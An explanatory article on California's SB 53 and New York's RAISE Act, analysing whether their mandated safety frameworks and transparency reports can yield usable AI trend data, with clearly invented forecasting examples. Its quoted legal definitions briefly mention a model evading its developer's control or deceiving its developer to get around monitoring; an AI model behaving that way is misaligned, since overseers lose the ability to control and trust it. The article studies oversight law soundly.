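# Public Filings under California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as Data on AI Trends

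## What are the two laws, and what would make their filings usable as trend data?

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act regulate the largest AI models. Both require the biggest companies building them to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and manage the risk of a catastrophe. Both also require a transparency report with each new model. Companies send other material, chiefly on the risks of models they use in-house, to a state agency in confidence. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. The RAISE (Responsible AI Safety and Education) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

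Legislators wrote the two laws for public safety and accountability, but the filings the laws require may also help people who forecast AI progress. Forecasters need trend data, meaning repeated, dated measurements of the same quantity that they can compare over time or between developers. Much of what they most want to measure happens inside a handful of companies. The filings could supply some of this data, depending on what the companies must publish and in what form.

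### The legal definitions

The California law, archived online by AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and New York's law, published by the New York State Senate as the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, define their main terms in almost the same words. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so further training can bring an older model above the threshold. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, such a model. Heavier duties apply to large frontier developers, those whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

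Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve the model doing one of these things:

- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
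- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Both laws exclude risks from information that is already public in much the same form, risks from lawful activity of the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. They also don't require anyone to assess some things a forecaster might care about, such as jobs or how fast models improve at mathematics.

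The definition of a critical safety incident, which developers must report to the state, is narrower still. Three of the four kinds involve actual harm: death or injury from tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), death or injury from loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass. The fourth, which can occur before any harm does, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

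### From a veto to two matching laws

In 2024, before SB 53, the California legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of large models to adopt safeguards and would have created a state board to oversee them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. He also rejected any solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". Such an analysis needs trend data, which no law required developers to provide in 2024.

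Newsom asked three academics, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to lead a working group. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) presented the group's findings in June 2025 and set out a "trust but verify" approach. It starts from the "evidence dilemma" described in an earlier international report on AI safety. Governments that act on thin evidence may adopt measures that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for better evidence, they may be too late. One way to ease the dilemma is to write policy that produces evidence, and the obvious first step is to make developers publish, since they know the most about their own models. They were not publishing much, and in a 2024 index cited by the working group, 14 major developers scored an average of 31% for openness about measures to reduce risk.

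The case for the "verify" half comes from older industries. ExxonMobil's researchers modeled global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, according to an estimate Bommasani and colleagues cite, while the company publicly treated the subject as speculative. The working group concluded that disclosure needs outside evaluators and whistleblower protections. It also addressed the complaint that disclosure rules invite "transparency washing", in which companies publish documents but change nothing of substance. It replied that transparency is a means to accountability and often not enough by itself.

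The working group had already tried to find a trend in company documents. In February 2025, Anthropic wrote of a "substantial probability" that its next model would need stronger safeguards, and in May it added them to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. In April, OpenAI described its models as on the cusp of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks. Together, these statements are some evidence that dangerous capabilities were increasing, but nobody could calculate a rate of change from them because each company used its own scale.

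Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) presents it as a response to the working group, whose leaders wrote, a little cautiously, that the act "moves us towards" their principles. Their caution seems fair because, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains, the new bill dropped SB 1047's yearly independent audits and some of the detail about testing, both of which would have helped an outsider check a developer's figures. The bill also kept a computing threshold, despite the veto message.

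Still, the legislature's stated aims are close to a forecaster's. The act's opening findings call for legislation to "track the frontier" of AI research, and for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" because voluntary publication had been uneven. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a summary of a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing such laws, also treats SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy.

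New York took a more roundabout path. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, having already agreed on amendments with legislative leaders, as the National Law Review noted in *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). Hochul's signing memorandum complained of broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The rewritten act, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, copies most of its definitions from California. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), another law firm's guide, compares the versions:

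| | RAISE Act, December 2025 | RAISE Act as amended, matching SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing cost, or distilled from such a model | Over 10^26 operations, later training included |
| Main group of developers | Over $5 million in computing cost on one frontier model and over $100 million in total | Over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Harm | 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage |
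| Independent audit | Every year | None |

(To distill a model is to train a new one on the outputs of an existing one.) The amendments also removed a ban on deploying models that create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Under the original wording, the two states would have covered different sets of companies and models, and their filings would have been hard to combine. Now one document can largely satisfy both laws, which helps anyone collecting data, but they lose the audit requirement that the amendments removed. New York kept some features of its own, including a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with California's 15 days, and the power of a new office in its Department of Financial Services to consider further publication requirements.

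As of 6 December 2026, no filing has come due under the RAISE Act. The New York office opened its registration portal on 10 November, and large frontier developers have until 1 January 2027 to register, according to EconoTimes's *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). All the evidence on how developers behave under these laws therefore comes from California's first year. Illinois has also enacted a similar law, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups with the other two.

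### What a forecaster does with a series

Suppose that a developer gives every new model the same set of software tasks, and knows how long a skilled person needs for each. With each release it publishes the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. The invented results for 2026 are 2 hours on 1 January, 4 hours on 1 April, 8 hours on 1 July and 16 hours on 1 October. The length doubles every three months, so *t* months after 1 January it is

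*h*(*t*) = 2 × 2^(*t*/3) hours.

Setting *h* to 40 hours, a working week, gives *t* = 3 × log₂(20), or about 13 months, so the forecast is that a model will manage a 40-hour task at the end of January 2027. This assumes that the pace holds, which four data points cannot establish, so a careful forecaster would give a range of dates. But the assumption is explicit and can be checked against the next filing.

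Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power used to train leading models has grown about fourfold a year. At that rate, a developer whose largest training run is a tenth of the legal threshold would cross it in about 20 months.

### Five tests for trend data

Neither statute sets a standard for usable data. A forecaster needs five things from a series: known coverage, a constant definition, known dates, a number or ordered category with stated uncertainty, and a record that outsiders can check and archive. Real series rarely meet all five fully. Forecasters can usually tolerate a small failure they know about, but a hidden one can ruin the forecast, as the invented series shows.

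Coverage is known when a reader can list every model that belongs in the series and see which ones are missing. Suppose a second developer had a model at 32 hours on 1 October but published nothing because it used the model only in-house. The real frontier is then one doubling ahead of the published series, and at the same pace it reaches 40 hours at the end of October 2026, three months before the forecast date. A forecaster who knew that an unreported model existed could at least allow for it. SB 53 touches on this problem by requiring California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the act's main definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to consider whether outsiders can verify who falls under them.

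The definition also has to stay constant. Suppose that from July the developer counts a task as solved if the model succeeds in any one of several attempts, and that this looser rule doubles the result. Under the old rule, the series would have been 2, 4, 4, 8. That is two doublings in nine months, which delays the projected 40-hour mark until mid-August 2027. Every published number is accurate, but the forecast based on them is off by more than six months. Developers often have good reasons to change a test, such as when models solve nearly all of it, and in 2025 Bommasani and colleagues described evaluation methods as "nascent and ad hoc". The usual remedy is to run the old and new tests once on the same model, so that readers can join the two series.

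A model can be dated by the end of its training, the day it was tested or the day it was released, and the choice affects the forecast. If the developer measured the 16 hours on 1 August but published the figure on 1 October, the series covers three doublings in seven months instead of nine, and the forecast moves earlier, to early November 2026. A constant delay would do less damage, because if every figure came out two months late, the doubling time would be unaffected and the forecaster could subtract two months from the forecast date.

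Filings are also most useful when they give a value as a number with its uncertainty. Suppose the October figure is 16 hours, give or take a factor of two. If the true value is 8, the forecast crossing of 40 hours falls in mid-August 2027, and if it is 32, in late October 2026. A reader who sees only "16" can't tell that the forecast spans almost ten months. Ordered categories can also work, though they give less information. With a single capability threshold at 10 hours (the level at which a developer's framework calls for stronger safeguards), the successive filings would be recorded as below, below, below, above. That record shows that the model crossed 10 hours between July and October but not how fast capability was growing, so it can't support a forecast for 40 hours. Several thresholds would give more information. A statement that the model is "significantly more capable" than the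 last one provides no data point.

The last test is whether readers can tell when a developer has changed a filing. Suppose the developer later replaces the January figure of 2 hours with 4, in the same document at the same web address, without a note. The series now starts higher and looks flatter, and the forecast moves from the end of January to the end of March 2027. Only someone who saved the original can see the change and ask about it. Bommasani and colleagues similarly write that disclosures should be "available, shareable, legible, and verifiable". Saving a copy takes a minute, but verifying a figure by repeating the measurement requires access to the model and the test questions. A developer may have good reason to keep those private when the subject is weapons.

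## What must developers publish?

A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework that covers all its frontier models and a transparency report for each model it deploys. Smaller frontier developers must publish only a short form of the report. SB 53, which AGORA archives, and New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that rewrote the RAISE Act, list the contents of both documents in nearly the same words. Almost all of the required content is prose. A developer has to explain how it deals with catastrophic risk, but as the texts stand, it could comply with both laws without publishing any test scores.

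### The safety framework

Under SB 53, the framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects:

1. working national standards, international standards and industry best practice into the framework;
2. defining capability thresholds, possibly in several tiers, and assessing models against them;
3. applying mitigations (safeguards) based on the results of those assessments;
4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house;
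5. using third parties to assess the risks and the effectiveness of the safeguards;
6. updating the framework, including what triggers an update and when a modified model needs a new transparency report;
7. securing the weights of unreleased models against tampering and theft;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. running internal governance that makes sure the company follows these processes;
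10. assessing and managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

The thresholds matter most to a forecaster, because filings that report against a fixed threshold form a series of ordered categories, but developers choose their own. Neither law specifies how many thresholds to set, how high to set them or whether they must be expressed as test results, so two companies can fully comply with thresholds that aren't comparable. Legislators knew that developers would have this discretion. Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee that reviewed the bill, said that companies "will be defining their own safety protocols" and would then have to publish and follow them, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025).

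A developer's rule for when a modified model needs a new report also affects the data. Both laws require a report for a "substantially modified" model without defining the term, and each developer explains in its framework which changes it counts as substantial. A company that counts only major changes could release several upgrades under one report, while a company that counts smaller ones would produce a data point for each upgrade.

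Large developers must review their frameworks at least once a year and update them "as appropriate". They don't have to publish the outcome of a review that changes nothing, so an outsider who finds the same framework online after 14 months can't tell whether the company reviewed it.

A developer that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. This could be one of the more useful duties for a forecaster, because a company that raises a threshold must explain why, and readers can then adjust their series. However, neither law defines "material" or requires the developer to mark the changed passages or keep the old version online. The 30-day delay can also cause confusion. If a developer raises a threshold on 1 March, releases a model on 10 March and publishes the new framework on 31 March, readers could spend three weeks comparing the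 model's results with a threshold that no longer applies.

### The transparency report

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every report must include seven basic items, and large frontier developers must also include four summaries.

| Required item | Who must publish it | Kind of data |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's website | Every frontier developer | Free text |
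| A way for people to contact the developer | Every frontier developer | Free text |
| Release date | Every frontier developer | Date |
| Supported languages | Every frontier developer | Category |
| Types of output, such as text or images | Every frontier developer | Category |
| Intended uses | Every frontier developer | Free text |
| General restrictions or conditions on use | Every frontier developer | Free text |
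| Summary of catastrophic risk assessments | Large developers only | Free text |
| Summary of the results | Large developers only | Free text |
| Summary of how far third-party evaluators were involved | Large developers only | Free text |
| Summary of other steps taken under the framework | Large developers only | Free text |

Developers don't have to report any item on the list as a number, and only the release date is inherently a measurement. A reader could count the languages, but "supported" is undefined, and the count would reveal little about dangerous capabilities. A developer could report the extent of third-party involvement as a number of hours or testers, but a one-sentence description would also meet the requirement.

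A forecaster can use release dates to work out how often each developer releases models and whether the gaps are shrinking, but not how much better each model is. In the invented series of task lengths, the developer would have to publish the four release dates. It could choose whether to publish the task lengths in hours, the dates it ran the tests, and the dates it finished training the models.

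The summary of results is the most promising of the remaining items, but a summary can be very short. A hypothetical large developer could arguably cover all four summaries in four sentences: "We assessed the model under our framework for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks. It reached none of our thresholds. One outside evaluator tested it before release. We applied our standard safeguards."

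The summaries do contain one data point, the statement that the model reached no threshold. According to the Assembly's floor analysis, *SB 53* (2025), reports would have to cover whether a model had reached any of the developer's risk thresholds, but the enacted clause mentions only "results". Still, omitting a crossed threshold would be hard to defend under the ban on misleading statements, so readers can reasonably expect developers to report crossings. Readers can therefore place each model in an ordered category, though only on its developer's own scale.

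### What no clause requires

Neither law requires a developer to publish:

- the computing power used to train the model;
- the cost of training;
- the number of parameters;
- the training data;
- any benchmark score;
- test methods in enough detail for someone else to repeat them.

The first omission is odd, because the laws use computing power to determine which models they cover. A developer has to know whether training a model took more than 10^26 operations, but it doesn't have to publish the figure. A model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations and one trained with 10^27, about nine times as many, could have identical reports. A report also doesn't prove that a model is above the threshold, since developers can publish the same kind of document for smaller models.

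Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) gave SB 53 a score of zero on training data because the act has no provisions on where the data comes from. It rated the act "partial" on transparency and considered the volume of disclosure strong. Another California law, AB 2013, partly fills the gap. It already requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data, according to the official digest in the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025). AB 2013 grew out of consumer protection. According to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), legislators hoped it would reduce bias and ease privacy and copyright problems, so its purpose was not to track capabilities.

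### No standard form

New York's legislature repeated California's finding that reporting should be "mandatory, standardized, and objective". But the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, notes that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures".

The committee's description is a better guide than the finding to what developers will publish, because findings impose no duties. Reporting under SB 53 is mandatory, but it is standardized only in that every developer works from the same list of headings, without common rules for measuring what they report. The reporting is also hard to call objective, because the developer chooses the tests, runs most of them and writes the summary. The finding was added only after the July 2025 draft, which required much more detail.

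The laws don't prescribe a layout. Developers can include the required information in a larger document, such as a system card or model card. This saves companies from writing the same information twice, and it probably helps readers too, because a system card can contain test results that the laws don't require. SB 53 also encourages, but doesn't require, developers to match or exceed industry best practice in their disclosures. New York's law has no such provision.

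Required and voluntary material look alike in a system card because no clause makes the developer label the legally required parts. A developer that drops a table of scores from its next card has probably broken no rule, but anyone tracking those scores over time can no longer continue the series. The committee's September analysis also warns that model cards vary widely in detail, which can make some models look safer than they are. A company that publishes alarming results may seem to have a more dangerous model than a competitor that publishes none.

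Anthropic supported the bill, arguing that without it, competition could push developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programs. The law prevents a large developer from ending publication altogether, but the developer can still remove the numbers from what it publishes.

### Redactions

A developer may redact either document where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with state or federal law. The published version must describe the character of the redaction and justify it, but only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". The developer must keep the unredacted information for five years. No clause requires a regulator to approve a redaction first.

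A described redaction is much more useful to a forecaster than an unexplained omission. If a developer notes that it has removed a biological test score for public safety, readers know that the score exists and can mark the gap in their series. But developers will rarely need to redact a score, because the laws require only summaries. A developer can leave the score out of the summary and have no redaction to describe, so a report without redactions may be less complete than one with several.

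SB 53 was meant to allow redactions from early on. In July 2025, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, a press release from the bill's author, said that companies would publish their protocols and risk evaluations "in redacted form to protect intellectual property". Three industry groups still objected to having to justify redactions. In a letter reproduced in the committee's September analysis, they argued that it would be better not to require disclosure of confidential information at all.

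### New York's "in detail"

The two laws list the same ten subjects but introduce them in slightly different words. California requires a framework that "describes how" the developer "approaches" them, while New York requires one that "describes in detail how" the developer "handles" them. This difference could matter, although the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls the frameworks required by the two states "identical".

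A company could describe its approach to thresholds in a paragraph of general principles. To describe in detail how it handles them, it should at least have to name the thresholds and explain how it tests for them. But New York's law doesn't define "in detail", and no filings are due there yet, so it's unclear how strictly the state will read the phrase. Developers that publish one framework for both states will have to meet New York's standard, so readers everywhere may get more detailed frameworks from January 2027.

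New York's extra wording applies only to the framework. Its list for the transparency report matches California's item by item, so it requires no additional numbers. New York will also publish a list of the large developers that register, which California does not do.

### What the California drafts contained

The draft of SB 53 that Bauer-Kahan's committee approved on 16 July 2025 was much closer to what a forecaster needs. An earlier analysis, also titled *SB 53*, which the committee prepared for that hearing, sets out the text with the committee's amendments. The main differences from the enacted law are these:

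| Subject | Draft of July 2025 | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Describes its subjects "in specific detail" | Describes how the developer approaches them |
| Test methods | Testing procedures, and how far outsiders could reproduce the assessments | Approach to defining and assessing thresholds |
| Thresholds | Whether the model reached one, and what the developer did about it | Summary of results and of other steps taken |
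| Outside evaluators | Time and extent of access, independence, and limits on what they could disclose | Summary of the extent of their involvement |
| Decision to deploy | Reasons, process and limitations of the assessments | Framework describes the review process; no reasons needed in the report |
| Risk from internal use | Published assessments | Confidential summaries for OES |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |

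The duties stayed in the bill through the summer. On 26 August, an outline of the bill in Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025) still included publishing internal-use assessments. PolicyRisk's *California SB 53* (2025), a bill tracker, lists only two later rounds of amendments, on 2 and 5 September, so one or both must have made the cuts.

The July draft also treated a model's first crossing of one of its developer's thresholds as a critical safety incident. The developer would have had 15 days to report it to the state attorney general, even if it had not released the model. These reports would have created a dated record of dangerous capabilities as they appeared. The draft kept the reports confidential, so outsiders would have seen only anonymized, aggregated information in a yearly summary. That summary could still have included a count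 of crossings, for which the enacted law provides no equivalent.

In its July analysis, the committee explained why it wanted more detail. If developers published their thresholds, outside experts could test models against them and check the reported results. The committee wanted assessments of internal use because the most serious risks might emerge well before deployment, when no transparency report is due. The Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, and its allies argued that the burden on large companies would be minimal compared with what those companies were already doing voluntarily.

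Industry groups objected partly on security grounds. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, wrote that detailed reports could reveal weaknesses to malicious actors and erode developers' competitive edge. In its view, even describing a redaction might expose something sensitive. A coalition that included the California Chamber of Commerce compared publishing detailed cybersecurity practices to a bank posting its camera locations and guard routines online.

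The coalition also argued that tests and safeguards have to change with the science, and that a developer should not have to keep an inferior safeguard because it had named that safeguard in its published protocol. It asked legislators to accept existing model cards instead of a new transparency report, with only a high-level summary of evaluations and any third-party involvement. The enacted law keeps the report but otherwise closely follows this request. In September, the Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups wrote that they appreciated the changes to the level of detail but still opposed the bill unless the legislature amended it further.

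The security argument is strong for some of the dropped duties and weak for others. An attacker could use a detailed account of how a company guards its model weights, or the full method of a bioweapons test, although the draft already allowed developers to redact such details. It's much harder to see how an attacker would benefit from knowing that a model had reached a threshold, or that an outside evaluator had nine days of access and could not publish its findings. The draft also addressed the worry about outdated safeguards by letting a developer change its protocol at any time if it published the new version and a justification within 30 days.

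The committee's September analysis attributes the narrowing of the bill as a whole to opponents' concerns but doesn't discuss these points individually, so the industry letters are the best available evidence of why particular duties were dropped.

The argument for audits, as the July analysis described it, was that developers should not evaluate themselves. The committee chose to start audits in 2030 because it was unclear whether there were enough qualified auditors. The legislature then dropped the audit requirement, which left enforcement relying more on trust than on verification, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*.

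Losing the audits probably matters less for trend data than it seems. The draft required auditors to check whether a developer had followed its protocol and whether the protocol was clear enough to check, but not to repeat any measurements. Still, the clarity check would have pushed developers to write precise thresholds. Audits may return in New York, where a proposed second RAISE Act would require them, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026).

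The late amendments to SB 53 added one item that a forecaster can use. They require the transparency report to include the model's release date, which was not on the July draft's list of contents.

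## Which developers and models are covered?

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report only when it deploys a new or substantially modified model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. A data series built from required reports therefore omits any model that misses one of these conditions, however capable it is. The computing threshold causes the most trouble for forecasters because they want to know what a model can do, and the threshold is based only on how much computation went into it.

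### Counting the operations

Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict text from a very large collection. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Both laws add up the computing operations used in the stages. A model with 7 × 10^25 operations of pretraining and 4 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning totals 1.1 × 10^26, which makes it a frontier model, although neither stage alone would have been enough.

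Including the later stages matters more than it used to. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pretraining accounted for 90% to 99% of the computation used to train a model, according to *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. In the example above, pretraining accounts for 64%. Epoch AI also lists kinds of computation that regulations often leave out, such as generating synthetic data (training material written by another model) and distillation.

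SB 53 seems to have this gap. The definition in AGORA's copy doesn't mention the operations a different model used to produce the training data. A developer could train a large model with 3 × 10^26 operations, then train a smaller one on its outputs with 5 × 10^25. The smaller model may perform nearly as well as the larger one on many tasks, but on a plain reading it is below the threshold. New York's original act explicitly covered distilled models, but the March 2026 amendments removed that coverage.

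A frontier model may also have no frontier developer. If one company releases a model trained with 9.5 × 10^25 operations, and another adds 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning, the result, at 1.15 × 10^26, is a frontier model. But a frontier developer must have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to reach the threshold. Neither company meets that definition, so it appears that nobody would have to report on the model.

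### Strong models below the threshold

A large frontier developer must report on each frontier model it releases, but not on its other models. It can release a very capable model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold for a frontier model, and publish nothing about it.

Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates had typically been too high. Anthropic then clarified that the figure includes training after pretraining, according to backslashN (2026) in the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform*. The figure is therefore close to the count the laws use.

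If so, SB 53 required no transparency report for most of the year's Claude models, and any system cards Anthropic published for them were voluntary. The law's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk may not fully cover those cards, because it refers to risk from a developer's "frontier models".

The effect on a forecast can be large. For example, the invented developer whose models' task lengths doubled every three months might have a rival that is three months behind. The leader trains more efficiently as the year goes on, while the rival uses more than 10^26 operations for every model. Both publish task lengths whenever they have to file a report.

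| Release date | Leader's task length | Leader's training operations | Rival's task length | Longest task length in a required report so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | 2 hours | 1.4 × 10^26 | 1 hour | 2 hours |
| 1 April | 4 hours | 1.2 × 10^26 | 2 hours | 4 hours |
| 1 July | 8 hours | 9 × 10^25 | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| 1 October | 16 hours | 8 × 10^25 | 8 hours | 8 hours |

The required reports show two doublings in nine months, when there were three. A forecaster who relied on them would expect models to handle a 40-hour task in mid-August 2027 instead of at the end of January. The error comes entirely from selection, because the leader's best models were left out of the series when they took little compute to train.

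The same selection would distort other measurements. Every model left in the series came from a large training run, so a reader could conclude that high capability always requires one. Report counts would also be a poor way to compare developers' activity. A company with eight releases a year, three of them above the threshold, might file three reports, while a less efficient company with four releases, all above the threshold, files four.

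As training becomes more efficient, developers will probably be able to build more capable models without having to report them. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov, who publishes estimates of training computation, considered what would follow if Anthropic's Fable 5.0 had taken 3 × 10^26 operations to train. He thinks methods introduced in 2026 make each operation about three times as productive. A developer could then match Fable 5.0 with about 10^26 operations, and slightly more progress would bring that training below the reporting threshold. If efficiency tripled every year, the strongest exempt model in one year would match a model trained today with 3 × 10^26 operations. In two years, it would match one trained today with 9 × 10^26.

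Forecasters can fill many of the gaps in the series by adding voluntary system cards, but a developer can stop publishing those at any time. It would also help to record which cards the law required, since readers can count on those continuing, though this requires knowing which models are above the threshold.

### Why outsiders can't settle who is covered

Neither law requires developers to publish the number of operations used to train a model, and informed outsiders have reached very different conclusions about coverage. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* said that no current model met the threshold, which it placed several orders of magnitude above existing training runs. It also estimated that the law covered five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Both statements can be true only if each company had begun training a frontier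 model but not finished one.

In *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, an explainer from the United States Studies Centre in Sydney, Shen and Lim counted three models above the threshold, from developers such as OpenAI and xAI. Their chart uses Epoch AI data, and the only OpenAI and xAI models labelled on it are GPT-4.5, Grok 3 and Grok 4. Its estimates could be off by a factor of two or more, but it's hard to see how they could be off by several orders of magnitude, so Shen and Lim are much more likely to be right.

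Estimates near the threshold are another matter. A common rule multiplies a model's parameters by the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in its training data, and then by six. Nesov had previously put Anthropic's Opus 4.x models at about 3 × 10^26 operations. That estimate fits a model with 650 billion active parameters, the ones it uses for each token, and 120 tokens of data per parameter:

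6 × (650 × 10^9) × (120 × 650 × 10^9) ≈ 3.0 × 10^26.

After Anthropic's statement, Nesov's revised guess was 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens for each:

6 × (450 × 10^9) × (60 × 450 × 10^9) ≈ 7.3 × 10^25.

The estimate fell by a factor of four, which moved the models from well above the threshold to below it. Model size affects the calculation twice, because larger models are generally also trained on more data, so a moderate error in size becomes a large error in operations. Nesov now guesses that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 are below the threshold and that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, are above it. These guesses are reasonable, but they don't establish which models the law covers.

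Estimates from hardware also depend on the number format used in training. An Nvidia H100 chip has a peak speed of roughly 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers, so 25,000 of them running for 90 days at 40% of peak would perform about 7.8 × 10^25 operations. With 8-bit numbers, the chips can work about twice as fast, and the total would be 1.6 × 10^26. The laws count an operation the same way in either format, so an outsider who knew the number of chips and the dates, but not the format, could put the model on the wrong side of the 10^26 threshold.

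Brookings also reports a worry that developers will deliberately stay just under 10^26 operations. In many fields, researchers can detect this kind of behavior from a cluster of cases just below a limit, but they can't here because the operation counts are private. Kaplan's statement doesn't show that Anthropic was avoiding the threshold either, since cheaper training is valuable regardless of the law.

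### The revenue test

A frontier developer with no more than $500 million in revenue has to publish only the seven basic items in a transparency report. A startup could raise billions of dollars and train one of the world's best models, but if it had very little revenue, it would not have to mention catastrophic risk in its report. The revenue test is based on the preceding calendar year, so a company that passes $500 million in March 2026 doesn't become a large frontier developer until January 2027.

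Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025) reports that the group advised against thresholds based on properties of the developer, such as headcount, because they could miss important companies. The group thought that training computation might be the "most attractive option". SB 53 uses both training computation and developer revenue, so a series of risk results can miss an efficiently trained model from a rich company as well as an expensive model from a company without much revenue.

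In New York, smaller developers may have less reason to file. They have the same duty to publish a basic report, but the law's main penalty clause, in the text from the New York State Senate, names only large frontier developers.

### Unreleased models and upgrades

A developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. A company that uses a model only internally hasn't deployed it, even if thousands of employees use it. Giving a model to outsiders mainly to develop or evaluate it doesn't count as deployment either. A preview for selected customers may count as deployment, depending on whether they are mainly using the model or testing it.

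Charts that Anthropic published in December include three internal models, dated August, September and November 2026, that the company had not released, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. The November model scored clearly higher on general capability than Fable 5.2, the strongest Claude model then available to the public. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had published a similar chart that also included an unreleased model from November. Both companies published these data voluntarily. SB 53 would not have required a transparency report on any of these four unreleased models, whatever their size.

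If Anthropic releases the November model in February 2027, a series based on reports will record its abilities three months late. Developers don't have to keep such delays constant. A company that held back its models for a year over safety concerns would appear to have stopped making progress, while one that released a backlog would appear to have sped up.

Upgrades create smaller gaps in the series, because developers often continue training an existing model and decide which changes call for a new report. Nesov guesses, for example, that Fable 5.2 is Fable 5.0 with more pretraining. Operations accumulate across versions, so an upgrade can also make a model reportable for the first time. A developer might release a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations without a report, then add 1.5 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning and have to report on the new version. The series would then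 start with the upgraded version, and a reader might mistake its abilities for a sudden advance.

### Developers outside the two states

SB 53's definition of a frontier developer doesn't mention location. New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. It also exempts academic research at New York's accredited colleges and universities, but this should make little difference unless one of them trains a model of this size.

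Many AI companies have an obvious connection to California, and California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) counts 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies in the state. A foreign developer that posts its model's weights online for anyone to download may also be deploying the model in California and New York, but officials would have trouble collecting a penalty if it has no office or customers in either state. When such a company files nothing, outsiders can't tell whether its model was below the threshold or the company ignored the law. A series built from these filings therefore mostly describes American developers and can't show how far ahead or behind foreign ones are.

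### New York's list of developers

New York's law will produce the first official public list of covered companies. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement with the DFS office, the part of the Department of Financial Services that administers the act. The statement gives the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. The office must publish a list of the developers that have filed. A company that fails to file can face a penalty of $1,000 a day, which is tiny for a business with more than $500 million in revenue. The penalties for breaking the act's publication rules are larger.

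A company's presence on the list means that it has trained a frontier model or begun to train one, unless it registered out of caution. If a listed company has published no transparency report, it probably hasn't deployed a frontier model since the law took effect, though it may have deployed one and broken the law by not publishing a report. Without the list, an outsider couldn't distinguish such a company from one that the law doesn't cover.

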